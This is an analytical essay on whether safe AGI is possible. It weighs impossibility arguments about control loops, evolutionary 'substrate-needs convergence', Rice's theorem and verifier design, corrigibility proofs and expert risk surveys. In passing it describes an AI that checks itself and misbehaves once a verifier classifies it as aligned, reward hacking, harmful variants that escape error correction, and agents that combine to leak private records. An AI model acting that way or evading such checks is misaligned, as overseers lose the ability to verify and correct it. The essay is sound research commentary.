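Without a proof either way, people have to start from a prior, the credence they hold before looking at the detailed arguments. Ellen argues that the prior for long-term AGI safety should be low. He says most problems that anyone could specify have no solution, because they combine requirements that can't all hold at once. Engineers don't notice this because of survivorship bias, since they mostly hear about problems that somebody has solved or is still working on.

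Ellen's list of failures includes squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle. It also includes formal systems of mathematics that would be consistent, complete and decidable, and distributed databases that would stay consistent and available even when the network splits. Skilled people worked on some of these problems for decades or longer before somebody proved that the requirements conflict. Ellen also lists perpetual motion, and he borrows Landry's phrase "Perpetual General Benefit Machine" to describe aligned AGI. He claims only that the list should make people question their confidence.

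The commenter who gave alignment a 60% chance started from the opposite assumption, that a problem is probably solvable unless a theorem rules it out or a solution would break the laws of physics. In the commenter's view, neither is true of alignment.

The commenter's rule is hard to use because it can mean two things. If it covers every theorem and law, including those nobody has discovered, it is nearly true by definition but useless, since the dispute is about whether such a theorem exists. If it covers only known ones, it fails when a task is impossible but nobody has proved it yet, as was the case with squaring the circle for some 2,000 years.

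Even so, the lack of a proof that a problem is impossible is some evidence that it is solvable, and the harder people have looked for a proof, the stronger that evidence is. Suppose someone starts with a 50% credence that alignment is impossible. If it is impossible and a search would have had an 80% chance of proving so, a failed search should lower that credence to about 17%. If the chance was only 10%, the credence should fall only to about 47%. Ellen says few alignment researchers have asked whether the dangers they study are beyond any possible control. If so, the lack of a proof is closer to the second case.

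Ellen's own reference class has a different weakness. "Most specifiable problems" depends on how one counts them, and it is easy to invent any number of contradictory requirements. People usually choose problems they see some reason to hope they can solve, and their success rate on those could be much higher. Ellen's examples are also selected, since they are famous because somebody proved them impossible, just as other problems are famous because somebody solved them. He acknowledges that flight and steering a rocket to the moon once seemed impossible too.

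Experts who were pessimistic without proof have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. Leonardo da Vinci told the seekers of perpetual motion in 1494 that they belonged with the alchemists, and he was right, though physicists didn't have the laws of thermodynamics to explain why until more than three centuries later. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* reports that Enrico Fermi said nuclear energy was fifty years off, if it was possible at all. About two years later he oversaw the first nuclear reactor. The essay suggests that he may have made up the fifty years, and warns that inventing a pessimistic number is no better than inventing a hopeful one.

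Many of the historical proofs also rule out only something very exact. Squaring the circle perfectly with a compass and straightedge is impossible, but anyone can get as close as they like. Engineers can't have every property they want in a distributed database, so they give up part of one property and still build useful databases. Alignment resembles the impossible problems on Ellen's list if it means a guarantee that machines which rewrite and replace themselves will never kill everyone. But a proof that this guarantee is impossible might not rule out alignment by Yudkowsky's much looser standard.

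Neither prior deserves much confidence, and a reasonable person could start almost anywhere between them. Even before anyone examines the specific arguments, the history makes 0% and 100% look overconfident, but it doesn't justify a figure as precise as 50%.

### What it would be worth to find out

Ellen points out that the direct way to test whether AGI can stay safe is to build one and see whether people die over the generations. Since nobody could repeat that experiment after a failure, he wants researchers to reason about the question first. They would define "control", "general AI" and "stay safe", state the physical and logical rules that apply, and check whether the requirements contradict one another.

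Ellen noted that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had spent tens of millions of dollars on technical research that assumes a solution exists. He suggested that it put a few million into research into the hypothesis that there is no solution before spending hundreds of millions more.

Another writer has proposed a $10 million prize for a proof that alignment is impossible. The proposal starts with the Manhattan Project scientists who calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Their answer was reassuring, but the writer imagines that they had found the opposite and that everyone could check the result. Governments might then have secured the world's uranium, monitored enrichment plants and severely punished anyone who tried to build a bomb. That world would have been frightening but survivable. If the same danger had existed and nobody had done the calculation, the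 first test would have killed everyone.

A clear proof about alignment could similarly make regulation much easier. If nobody won the prize, it would cost little apart from the work of judging entries. Failed attempts at a proof might also reveal how alignment could work.

The survival model gives a rough idea of what the knowledge would be worth. Take the 50% credence in solvability, and suppose that a fixed budget could do one of two things: raise the chance of solving alignment in time from 20% to 24%, or lower *b* from 70% to 69%. The gains in humanity's chance of survival are:

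| Use of the budget | If alignment is solvable | If it is impossible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 1.4 points | 0 points | 0.7 points |
| Reducing the chance of AGI | 0.9 points | 1.0 points | 0.95 points |

Someone who doesn't know whether alignment is solvable should choose the second option, for an average gain of 0.95 points. Someone who could find out first would choose research if alignment is solvable and the second option if it isn't, for an average gain of 1.2 points. Finding out would therefore add 0.25 points, or 20 million expected lives, through this one budget decision alone.

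A proof of impossibility could be worth far more if it changed what other people do. Suppose that alignment is impossible and a convincing proof would lower the chance that anyone builds AGI from 70% to 40%. That would raise the chance of survival from 30% to 60%. If there is a 50% chance that such a proof exists, and a search would have a 10% chance of finding it if it does, the expected gain is 1.5 percentage points, or 120 million expected lives. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the main benefit would come from persuading governments and companies, who would have to understand the proof and accept that it applied to the machines they were building.

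The comparison with the atmosphere is weakest here because the Manhattan Project's scientists had a definite physical event to calculate, while alignment researchers still disagree about what counts as AGI or as safety. Yudkowsky did describe in 2006 what an impossibility proof would have to show. In one form, it would show that people can't know that an AI's overall risk of failure will stay low if it modifies itself many times. But a company could accept such a proof and reply that it needs only an acceptable risk from a system it plans to restrict, not a guarantee over many rounds of self-modification.

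The prize's proposer also recognises that alignment could be impossible even if nobody can prove it. A mistaken proof that persuaded people could do harm by drawing researchers away from a problem they might have solved. The harm would be greatest if companies kept building AGI anyway.

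## How strong are the arguments that safe AGI is impossible?

People who call safe AGI impossible can mean four things. They might mean that it is logically impossible, like a married bachelor, because the definitions contradict each other, or physically impossible, like perpetual motion. They might mean that safety is impossible to guarantee, in which case a particular AGI could be safe although nobody could prove it beforehand. Or they might mean that safe AGI is impossible in the time available, which is close to Yudkowsky's view.

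In the survival model, *a* is the chance that an AGI is aligned if somebody builds it. If safe AGI is logically or physically impossible, *a* is zero. If safety is possible but can't be guaranteed, *a* could still be high. Nobody can guarantee that a surgeon won't make a fatal mistake, but most patients survive. If there is too little time to make AGI safe, *a* is low, but a delay would raise it. Several well-known arguments are meant to establish one of the stronger kinds of impossibility but support only a weaker one.

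### Superintelligence as uncontrollable by definition

The boldest claim is Rudnick's (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many domains, and Rudnick thinks that humans can't control one in any possible world. In outline, he reasons like this:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
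2. If humans solve the control problem, at least one human can limit what a superintelligence does.
3. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. So if humans solve the problem, some human is at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise is doubtful. Rudnick himself describes a fungus that controls ants, which are more intelligent than it is. The fungus takes over an ant's muscles and makes it climb a plant and bite down on a leaf, where the fungus can infect more ants. He replies that his premise covers only superintelligences, and that no fungus has ever limited a superintelligence.

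That avoids the counterexample, but a claim of logical impossibility has to hold in every scenario that can be described without contradiction. Suppose an engineer runs a superintelligence on an isolated computer whose battery lasts an hour, and it finds no way out before the power fails. The engineer has limited what the superintelligence can do despite being less clever. The plan may be foolish in practice, but it involves no contradiction.

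Rudnick's conclusion is also about control, which isn't the same as alignment. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggest that people could give an AI its instructions while it is still weak, and that it could keep them as it grew more powerful. Rudnick denies that this would be genuine control. Even if he is right, an AI that kept aims compatible with human survival would be aligned, so his argument gives no reason to set *a* to zero.

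### Ellen and Landry's control loop

Ellen and Landry rely on claims about the physical world. In 2023, Ellen put Landry's argument into plainer language, starting with his narrow definition of AGI as "self-sufficient learning machinery". This machinery maintains itself without people and learns by adjusting its parts, which are made of hard, artificial materials, to get results in many domains. An economy whose mines, factories and power stations no longer needed any people would be an AGI in this sense.

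Ellen uses "stays safe" to mean that there is a guaranteed limit on the chance that this machinery, including all its later versions, eventually destroys some condition that human life requires. "Eventually" means infinite time in theory, and decades to centuries in practice.

Ellen argues that any method of keeping the machinery safe has to work as a loop with five steps, and that each step has limits. Take a network of automated chip factories that is supposed not to poison its surroundings:

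1. **Detect.** Its sensors pick up only some chemicals, in the places where the sensors stand, and noise hides the faintest traces.
2. **Model.** The network has to represent soil, water and living things that are more complex than it is. It also can't model code that it will learn later from inputs it hasn't yet received.
3. **Simulate.** In chaotic systems such as the weather, differences too small to measure can grow into large ones, so forecasts fail.
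4. **Compare.** The network has to weigh very different effects against one another, using values on which people disagree.
5. **Correct.** By the time it acts, an effect may have spread beyond the reach of its equipment.

The losses compound over the five steps, so if each step handled 99% of the harmful effects that reached it, the whole loop would handle about 95% of them (0.99⁵). Control is therefore always incomplete, but Ellen accepts that this doesn't settle whether safe AGI is possible. That depends on whether we can achieve as much control as safety requires. A thermostat keeps a room habitable without tracking individual air molecules, because most of what the molecules do doesn't affect the people in the room.

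One of Ellen's critics doubted that alignment needs such a loop, and imagined people giving an AI a precisely defined goal that it then pursues without human correction. Ellen replied that the AI would still be acting in a world more complex than its model, so it would have to keep checking its results against its goal. This seems right for a system that acts over centuries, but it leaves open how much checking would be enough.

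Ellen distinguishes two possible conclusions. "Uncontainability" means that no method can soundly guarantee that the long-term risk of AGI killing everyone stays below an acceptable level, which leaves *a* unknown. "Convergence" means that this risk inevitably rises towards certainty over time, which makes safety physically impossible and *a* zero in the long run.

The limits of the control loop support uncontainability at most. A risk can persist forever without making disaster certain. If the machinery has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 100 centuries, and its chance of survival keeps falling towards zero after that. But if the machinery becomes more reliable and the risk halves every century, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving forever. To establish convergence, Landry and Ellen need a reason why the risk wouldn't fall quickly enough,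 and the reason they give is evolution.

### Substrate-needs convergence

Machine parts wear out, so self-sufficient machinery has to keep making replacements. It also keeps changing, because it learns new code and revises its hardware. Some of these changes will happen to affect the surroundings in ways that help the altered parts last or multiply, so those parts will become more common. Nobody has to intend this. As Ellen points out, small dinosaurs had no motive for turning hair-like growths into feathers.

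Ellen and Landry argue that the machinery remakes its surroundings to suit its needs over many generations of parts. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where a substrate is the material something is made of. Machines and people need different conditions because they are made of different materials. Making chips involves melting material at more than 1,400°C, and finished chips run best when very cold, but a human body can't survive either extreme. Ellen grants that machinery could measure and control temperature locally, but he worries about the countless other conditions that its sensors wouldn't track.

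Instrumental convergence is the better-known idea that an AI with almost any goal would plan to acquire resources because they help it reach that goal. Substrate-needs convergence does not depend on such planning, so it could happen even in machinery whose plans were entirely benevolent.

Ellen thinks error correction would make the problem worse in one respect. If the machinery removes every harmful variant it can detect, the ones left to multiply are those it can't detect. He compares them to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reaches its next host. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but can't remove it.

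Landry estimates that selection of this kind would destroy the ecosystem in under 500 years. Ellen argues that it would be fast, partly because hardware would reproduce in days or months and machines can copy code almost instantly. These are reasons to think that machines would evolve faster than animals, but they don't yield a figure of 500 years.

### Could an aligned system resist selection?

The same critic argued that a sufficiently aligned and intelligent AI would notice the danger and choose a policy that avoided it, shutting down itself and every other AI if necessary. Ellen answered that no system can do this, however intelligent, because selection acts on all the physical effects of the system's parts, and the system can control only a tiny share of those effects.

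Selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how well variants survive, and an aligned system could still work against each of these. It could keep several copies of every design and use the version that most of them share. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption, a majority of three copies would be corrupted about three times in a trillion. The system could also decide how many of each part to make, as a factory does with screws, so that parts have no influence over how many successors they have.

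Ellen replies that redundancy works for systems such as aircraft software because engineers know what they are protecting and conditions stay fairly stable. An AGI keeps learning patterns it didn't understand before, so it can't know how the new code will behave. Perfect copying would also preserve any unnoticed harmful side effects. This is a serious objection to the idea that error-correcting codes alone solve the problem. But it doesn't show that machinery can't learn some things while holding others fixed, or that it couldn't slow its learning enough to check the results.

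The critic's point about shutting down also shows how much Landry's argument depends on the definition of AGI. An AI could do most of what humans can do while people still ran the mines and chip factories that supplied its parts. If such an AI were aligned and accepted Landry's argument, it could help people keep self-sufficient machinery from ever existing, and the process Landry describes would never start. Ellen expects companies to keep replacing workers until no people are left in the supply chain. This may be a good economic forecast, but physics does not require it.

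### Restraint over generations

Another commenter challenged the claim that useful behaviour must eventually win out, citing parents who teach infants to use the toilet and the many Hindus who have refused for thousands of years to eat cows, although the meat would feed them. The commenter suggested that an AI could have something like an instinct against pollution, and that a civilisation of AIs could have a culture that protected the Earth.

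Ellen answered that infants depend on adults and descend from ancestors who survived by heeding their elders, while an AGI would depend on nobody. Living cows are useful to people and need much the same environment. People's restraint toward cows is also incomplete, since some people in India slaughter them. He argued that nearly all of the machine population would have to hold back, because a small group that kept expanding could still kill everyone.

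He added that a few thousand years is short by the standards of human evolution. Generations are probably a fairer measure than years, although counting in years favors the commenter, because Landry expects the machines to need less than 500. Four thousand years is about 160 human generations, while hardware that replaced itself every month would go through 6,000 generations in 500 years. The examples show that a society can resist a temptation for a long time, but they provide little evidence of whether machines could do so for 6,000 generations without a fatal lapse.

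Multicellular animals may be a closer comparison. Cells that divide faster than they should can outcompete their neighbours and cause cancer, so selection always operates inside the body. No immune system tracks every effect of every cell, but bodies suppress cancer well enough for animals to have lasted hundreds of millions of years. A controller can therefore succeed without being as complex as what it controls.

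Ellen could fairly reply that evolution favoured bodies that suppressed cancer, but he expects it to work against machines that spend resources protecting people, because the protection does nothing for the machines. The cancer comparison still counts against the general claim that control must fail because selection acts on more effects than any controller can reach. To defend his conclusion, Ellen would have to show that selection against protecting humans is strong and varied enough to defeat every possible safeguard.

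### Has anyone shown more than practical difficulty?

The commenter who raised the cows accepted that the pressure Landry describes is real but thought it showed practical difficulty at most. We can easily imagine simple worlds in which a controller does manage its environment, so the contradiction can't be purely logical. Even in our world, machines could build most of their industry elsewhere in the solar system or come to live in symbiosis with people.

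Ellen replied that machines couldn't all decide to leave, any more than an invasive species could decide to leave Australia, and that some would stay because staying took fewer resources. He also argued that if alignment were unsolvable in practice, that would be reason enough to restrict AI. That is a reasonable position on policy, but if alignment is only very difficult in practice, *a* is above zero, and the small-chance argument survives this objection.

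A reader told Ellen that evolution's victory over control seemed "more asserted than proven". He replied by repeating that selection works across a much larger space of effects than any controller can, and asked doubters to show that the machinery could model that selection well enough to counter it. Anyone planning to build an AGI should have to show this, but someone who only doubts that safe AGI is impossible doesn't have to, because whoever claims an impossibility has to rule out every solution.

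Ellen's 2023 account leaves out the formal reasoning for brevity. He asks people to check Landry's premises one at a time and complains that they respond with quick counterexamples. The complaint has some merit, because the commenters often argued about machines' intentions when Landry and Ellen were talking about unintended effects. But a single sound counterexample refutes a universal claim, and Ellen's answers to the better ones rest on estimates of how strong selection would be. As he presents it, the argument makes a plausible case that safety can't be guaranteed over centuries. It also describes how safety could be physically impossible, but doesn't prove that it is.

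### Yampolskiy and the burden of proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control advanced AI. He wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem could be solved in principle. He thinks researchers should establish that it can be solved before trying to solve it, because computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't in a known unsolvable class before working on it.

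Much of Yampolskiy's case applies limits from other fields to AI. One is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that when voters rank three or more options, no rule for combining the rankings can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people find reasonable. An AI that tried to serve everyone's values would face a similar difficulty. Yampolskiy also cites writers who argue that people's values conflict too sharply for any single goal to represent them all. Others he cites think there will always be some gap between an AI's goals and human ones, and that a powerful AI could exploit this gap.

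These arguments are strongest against an AI meant to give everyone what they want, and weaker against one meant to leave people alive and free to go on disagreeing. Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic defined control as the ability to steer a system into the set of outcomes the controller wants. By this definition, control is harder when the set is smaller, so reaching one exact future is much harder than avoiding extinction.

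The word "fully" also sets a high standard, one that people don't meet with their children, cars or governments. An AI could be aligned without being fully controlled, so Yampolskiy's conclusion doesn't make *a* zero. His argument about the burden of proof is stronger, because a company that could kill everyone ought to show that it won't. But failing to prove that safe AGI is possible doesn't prove that it's impossible.

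### What Rice's theorem rules out

Computer science has impossibility proofs, and several papers apply them to AI. The basic one is Alan Turing's proof that no program can always correctly predict whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, then stops if the predictor says it will run forever and runs forever if the predictor says it will stop. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no perfect predictor exists.

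Rice's theorem extends the result about stopping to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. Behaviour here means which outputs the program gives for which inputs, not how its code is written. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does. For any non-trivial property of behaviour, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

Suppose that a program counts as safe if it never sends a launch command, and that a perfect safety checker exists. To find out whether some program P ever stops, we could write a new program that runs P with its commands blocked and then sends a launch command. The new program is unsafe if P stops and safe if P runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible, so no perfect safety checker can exist.

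*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to alignment. The paper assumes that someone has already specified what people want by writing a "judge" that approves or rejects an AI's output for a given input. Even then, no verifier can determine for every possible AI whether the judge would approve all its outputs. The paper describes an AI that contains a copy of the verifier, uses it to check itself, and misbehaves if the verifier classifies it as aligned.

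In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make a related argument about confining an AI. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program a general-purpose computer can run, on inputs that might be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating such a system in advance, which they call infeasible in theory and in practice.

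The theorem rules out a single checker that works on every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular program is safe. A program that prints "hello" and stops will never send a launch command, and anyone can verify this by reading it. Similarly, engineers need to assess only the bridge they are going to build, not every bridge that anybody could design.

### Programs that people can check

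Melo and colleagues themselves argue that people should build AI out of parts and operations they have already proved aligned, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary AI afterwards. If each operation preserves alignment, builders can combine the parts in infinitely many ways and every resulting system will be aligned.

Their simplest design adds a filter. The judge examines each output the AI computes, and if the judge rejects it, the system substitutes one that the judge is known to approve. The whole system therefore never gives an output that the judge rejects. This works for any AI that always stops, including an ordinary neural network that carries out a fixed number of calculations. But the filter may make the system less useful, because the substitute could be a blank reply.

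An agent that calls a language model repeatedly may not stop, so the judge might never get a final output to examine. Melo and colleagues propose building in a limit, such as a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that this doesn't make the system aligned and only makes it possible, in principle, to find out whether it is.

With the filter, the difficulty lies in writing the judge. This is trivial for a program that must never output a number greater than 1, but for an AI that designs medicines or gives orders to factories, the judge would have to predict what each output will do in the world. The limits on modelling and simulation that Ellen describes apply to that prediction. So a correct proof about a program's outputs could still fail to prove that people will survive.

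Another objection is that Turing's and Rice's results assume unlimited memory, while real computers have finite memory. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that if an AI agent combines a fixed language model with a general computing device, no algorithm can predict whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on the agent's context, values and running time, an algorithm can answer the question, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists generally believe that the worst cases take exponentially long.

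Finite memory helps little in practice because there are too many cases to check. Trying every input to a network that accepts 1,000 bits, about as much as a short sentence, would take about 10³⁰¹ tests, more than anyone could finish. But these results concern either the worst case or one crude method, and a designer can choose systems whose structure makes them easier to check.

Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, one agent may be able to read private records but not send them anywhere, while another can send messages but not read the records. If the two are connected, they can leak the records. This is consistent with the result of Melo and colleagues, who allow only combinations that provably preserve alignment, but it means that connecting two safe agents doesn't automatically qualify.

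An imperfect test can still be very useful. Suppose that 1% of possible AGI designs are safe, and that a test passes every safe design but also 10% of the unsafe ones. If builders pick designs at random until one passes, the chance that they end up with a safe one rises from 1% to about 9%. Franco and Gershenson discuss relaxed notions of safety for practical use. Ellen's concern about error correction also applies here, because people who keep revising designs until they pass may select for unsafe designs that pass the test.

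### How much would agreement cost?

Other research examines what resources alignment would require even under ideal conditions. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi (2026), models alignment as a group of *N* people and AI systems trying to agree. They have *M* objectives, such as honesty or privacy, and each objective gives a score from 0 to 1 to each of the *D* states that a task could be in. The participants start with different beliefs and exchange messages. They have reached agreement when, with probability greater than 1 − *δ*, every pair's expected scores on every objective differ by no more than *ε*.

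Nayebi gives the participants every advantage in his main results. They are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, and receive every message intact. Even so, he proves that there are objectives and starting beliefs for which any method of communicating needs at least on the order of

*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*) bits.

For one person and one AI, with scores that must agree to within 0.01, this comes to about 27 bits per objective if we ignore an unknown constant factor. A million objectives would take 27 million bits, roughly the size of a digital photograph. The amount of communication becomes unmanageable only when the number of objectives is enormous. A task with 100 features that can each be present or absent has about 10³⁰ possible states, and nobody could communicate a separate objective for each one.

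For a narrower class of methods, the lower bound also includes the number of states:

*M* × *N*² × (*Dν* + log(1/*ε*)) bits,

where *ν* measures how far apart the participants' starting beliefs are. This class covers methods in which each bit of a message shifts beliefs by a limited amount, and the participants first construct a shared set of starting beliefs in a particular way. The participants' initial information must also fit together in a specified pattern.

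Nayebi also proves that agreement is always achievable in his model, which is the opposite of an impossibility result. Ideal participants need at most on the order of *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²) messages, which can be an enormous number but is finite.

The work required grows much faster for participants with limited computing power, who have to learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. In one example, with two participants, a single objective and very loose standards of agreement, the upper bound is about 10 to the power of 10¹³ basic operations, vastly more than the number of atoms in the universe. That many operations would be sufficient for one particular method, in which the participants must also convincingly imitate perfectly rational reasoners. A better method might need far fewer.

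Another of his results is a true lower bound, but only for methods based on sampling. If a disagreement concerns an event that occurs once in a million samples, finding it takes about a million samples. When the number of possible states is huge, the dangerous ones can be so rare that finding them by sampling would take exponentially long. Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking", in which an AI scores well by a flawed measure of what people want, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of situations. He recommends concentrating tests on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, and calls alignment "tractable in principle" if people limit the number of objectives and use the task's structure.

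One commenter on these results suggested that an AI might already have learned most of what it needs to know about human values from its training data, which could contain around 10¹⁵ bits. People would then only have to point it to the right part. This doesn't get around the lower bound, because the information still has to come from somewhere, but most of it could be easy to obtain.

Agreement also differs from alignment, because an AI could agree with people about what an objective means and then pursue something else. People who disagree about most things can still want the same protection from extinction. Nayebi's results are therefore strongest against trying to encode all human values, and much weaker against a short list of safety requirements.

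### A small target

A corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) splits an AI's goals into five, ranked so that safety always comes before the task. The AI should first defer to people, then preserve its off switch, then tell the truth, then avoid irreversible effects, and finally try to do its job well.

Nayebi proves that an AI with these goals is exactly corrigible in a single round of a simplified off-switch game. He also bounds the chance that it violates a safety property over many rounds, even if it has learned its goals with some error, plans imperfectly, and creates copies or successors. If an attacker can modify the AI, then once again no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified AI will ever stop being corrigible. But people can efficiently certify its safety over a limited period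 with a randomized method, and could then repeat the check.

These guarantees hold only if the AI has the five goals in the right order and the errors are as small as the theorem requires. One commenter saw this as the main obstacle. Almost every action has some tiny effect on the first goal, so an AI that maximises expected value and puts that goal absolutely first may never take the second into account. Nayebi replies that the safety goals concern only the AI's next step, which makes them easier to satisfy with certainty. The commenter accepted this for the mathematical model but still thought it would be hard to produce a real AI that was so short-sighted about safety. The theorems are evidence that corrigibility doesn't contradict itself, but they don't provide a way to train a large neural network to be corrigible.

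### What would make *a* equal zero?

Nobody has proved that *a* is zero. If substrate-needs convergence were sound, it would make *a* zero, but only for machinery that becomes self-sufficient, and only in the long run. The delay matters more than Ellen's emphasis on eventual extinction suggests. If aligned machinery kept people safe for 500 years before selection overcame it, about 65 billion people would be born in that time at today's rate of about 130 million births a year. That would still end in catastrophe, but it would be much better than extinction soon after someone builds an AGI.

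The argument should still lower a reasonable person's estimate. In the earlier illustration, a 50% credence that alignment is solvable led to an *a* of 5%. If someone reads Ellen and Landry and decides there is a 30% chance that convergence would defeat a solution that otherwise looked sound, their credence in solvability drops to 35% and *a* drops to 3.5%. With a 70% chance that somebody builds AGI, research that doubled the chance of solving alignment in time would now add 2.45 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, down from 3.5. Among 8 billion people, that is still 196 million expected lives.

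## What does the evidence say about the odds of success?

Anyone who argues from a "small but nonzero" chance concedes that alignment will probably fail. Many AI researchers, including some who work on alignment, don't believe that failure is likely.

### What AI researchers say when asked

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest of four large surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, according to the Hungarian business news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

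In one question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 survey, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

A typical respondent therefore gives humanity about a 90% chance of avoiding the worst outcomes, but this doesn't imply a 90% chance that an AGI would be aligned. In the survival model the chance of catastrophe is *b*(1 − *a*), and very different beliefs can make this 10%. Someone who puts *b* at 70% must put *a* at about 86%. Someone who is sure that AGI would kill everyone, but sees only a 10% chance that anybody builds it, also gets 10%, with *a* at zero. The second view is probably rare, because the respondents as a group gave even odds that machines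 will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

The figures warrant caution. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts used. The answers are also nearly two years old. Wording affects the answers too, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method compares four versions of the extinction question. In the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and colleagues found that the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the version. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of that survey's question.

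Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Both results can be right, because someone can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

### Why the estimates are hard to compare

People who work on AI safety tend to be gloomier. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in the field asked attendees about the risk to humanity, and 59 of them agreed to publish their answers.

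More estimates came out that September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported one from Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported estimates from Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Both came from interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees of AI companies. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* gives a more hopeful figure from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

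| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power, caused by AI | No limit stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 59 attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power, from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Hubinger | Extinction caused by AI | Next ten years | More than 10% |
| Nanda | Extinction caused by AI | No limit stated | At least 10% |
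| Irving | Extinction | No limit stated | About 50% |
| Greenblatt | Existential catastrophe from misalignment, if governments coordinate and safety work gets heavy investment | No limit stated | 7% |

Almost every row concerns a different event. The 59 attendees answered a question that didn't mention AI, and one of them was thinking mostly of disasters such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. They also disagreed about what counts as losing power. One excluded futures in which people deliberately hand power to AIs that keep many human values. Hubinger gave a lower limit for a single decade, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* adds that he considers the risk from present models low.

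One person's estimate can differ by a factor of four depending on whether the outcome is AI takeover or human extinction. A researcher who commented on the February figures put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction.

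Many of these people are also unrepresentative. The organisers of the meeting and Palisade both acknowledge that they heard disproportionately from people already worried about AI. Company employees also have a financial interest, and Mary Phuong of DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. In a forecasting tournament with a broader mix of experts and skilled amateur forecasters, estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

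The newest survey doesn't narrow this range. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. These answers can't be converted into odds because respondents may have used "very plausible" for different probabilities, such as 5% or 60%.

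None of this gives a reliable value for *a*, though it shows that the 5% used so far is pessimistic. A higher value wouldn't make research less worthwhile. With *b* at 70%, raising *a* from 85% to 86% adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival, the same as raising it from 5% to 6%. But a higher value would make building AGI easier to defend. The company whose entry raised *b* from 70% to 75% had to more than double *a* from 5% to avoid doing net harm, but if *a* starts at 85%, the company only needs to raise it to 86%.

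Greenblatt also addresses the premise that work raises the chance of success, describing risk as "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, the current odds matter less than how much they would improve with more effort.

### Karnofsky's case for luck

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in reply to Yudkowsky that humanity could survive without handling the problem well, which he called "success without dignity". Even if the groups working on AI risk did not grow, gain influence or have any surprising insights, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10%.

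Karnofsky's hope depends on AIs about as capable as people. Aligning them might be extremely hard, but it might also be easy. The models of 2023 learned mostly by predicting human text, which could give them a concept such as "do what my supervisor is hoping for". A modest amount of further training might then be enough to make them act on it. Companies could also attack their own models to expose bad behaviour, train models using measurements of what happens inside them, and train some AIs to look for faults in others.

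If this worked, aligned AIs could greatly outnumber misaligned ones. The aligned AIs might develop an alignment method that keeps working as AI improves, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict standards. They might also fix security flaws so well that people could contain even very capable systems.

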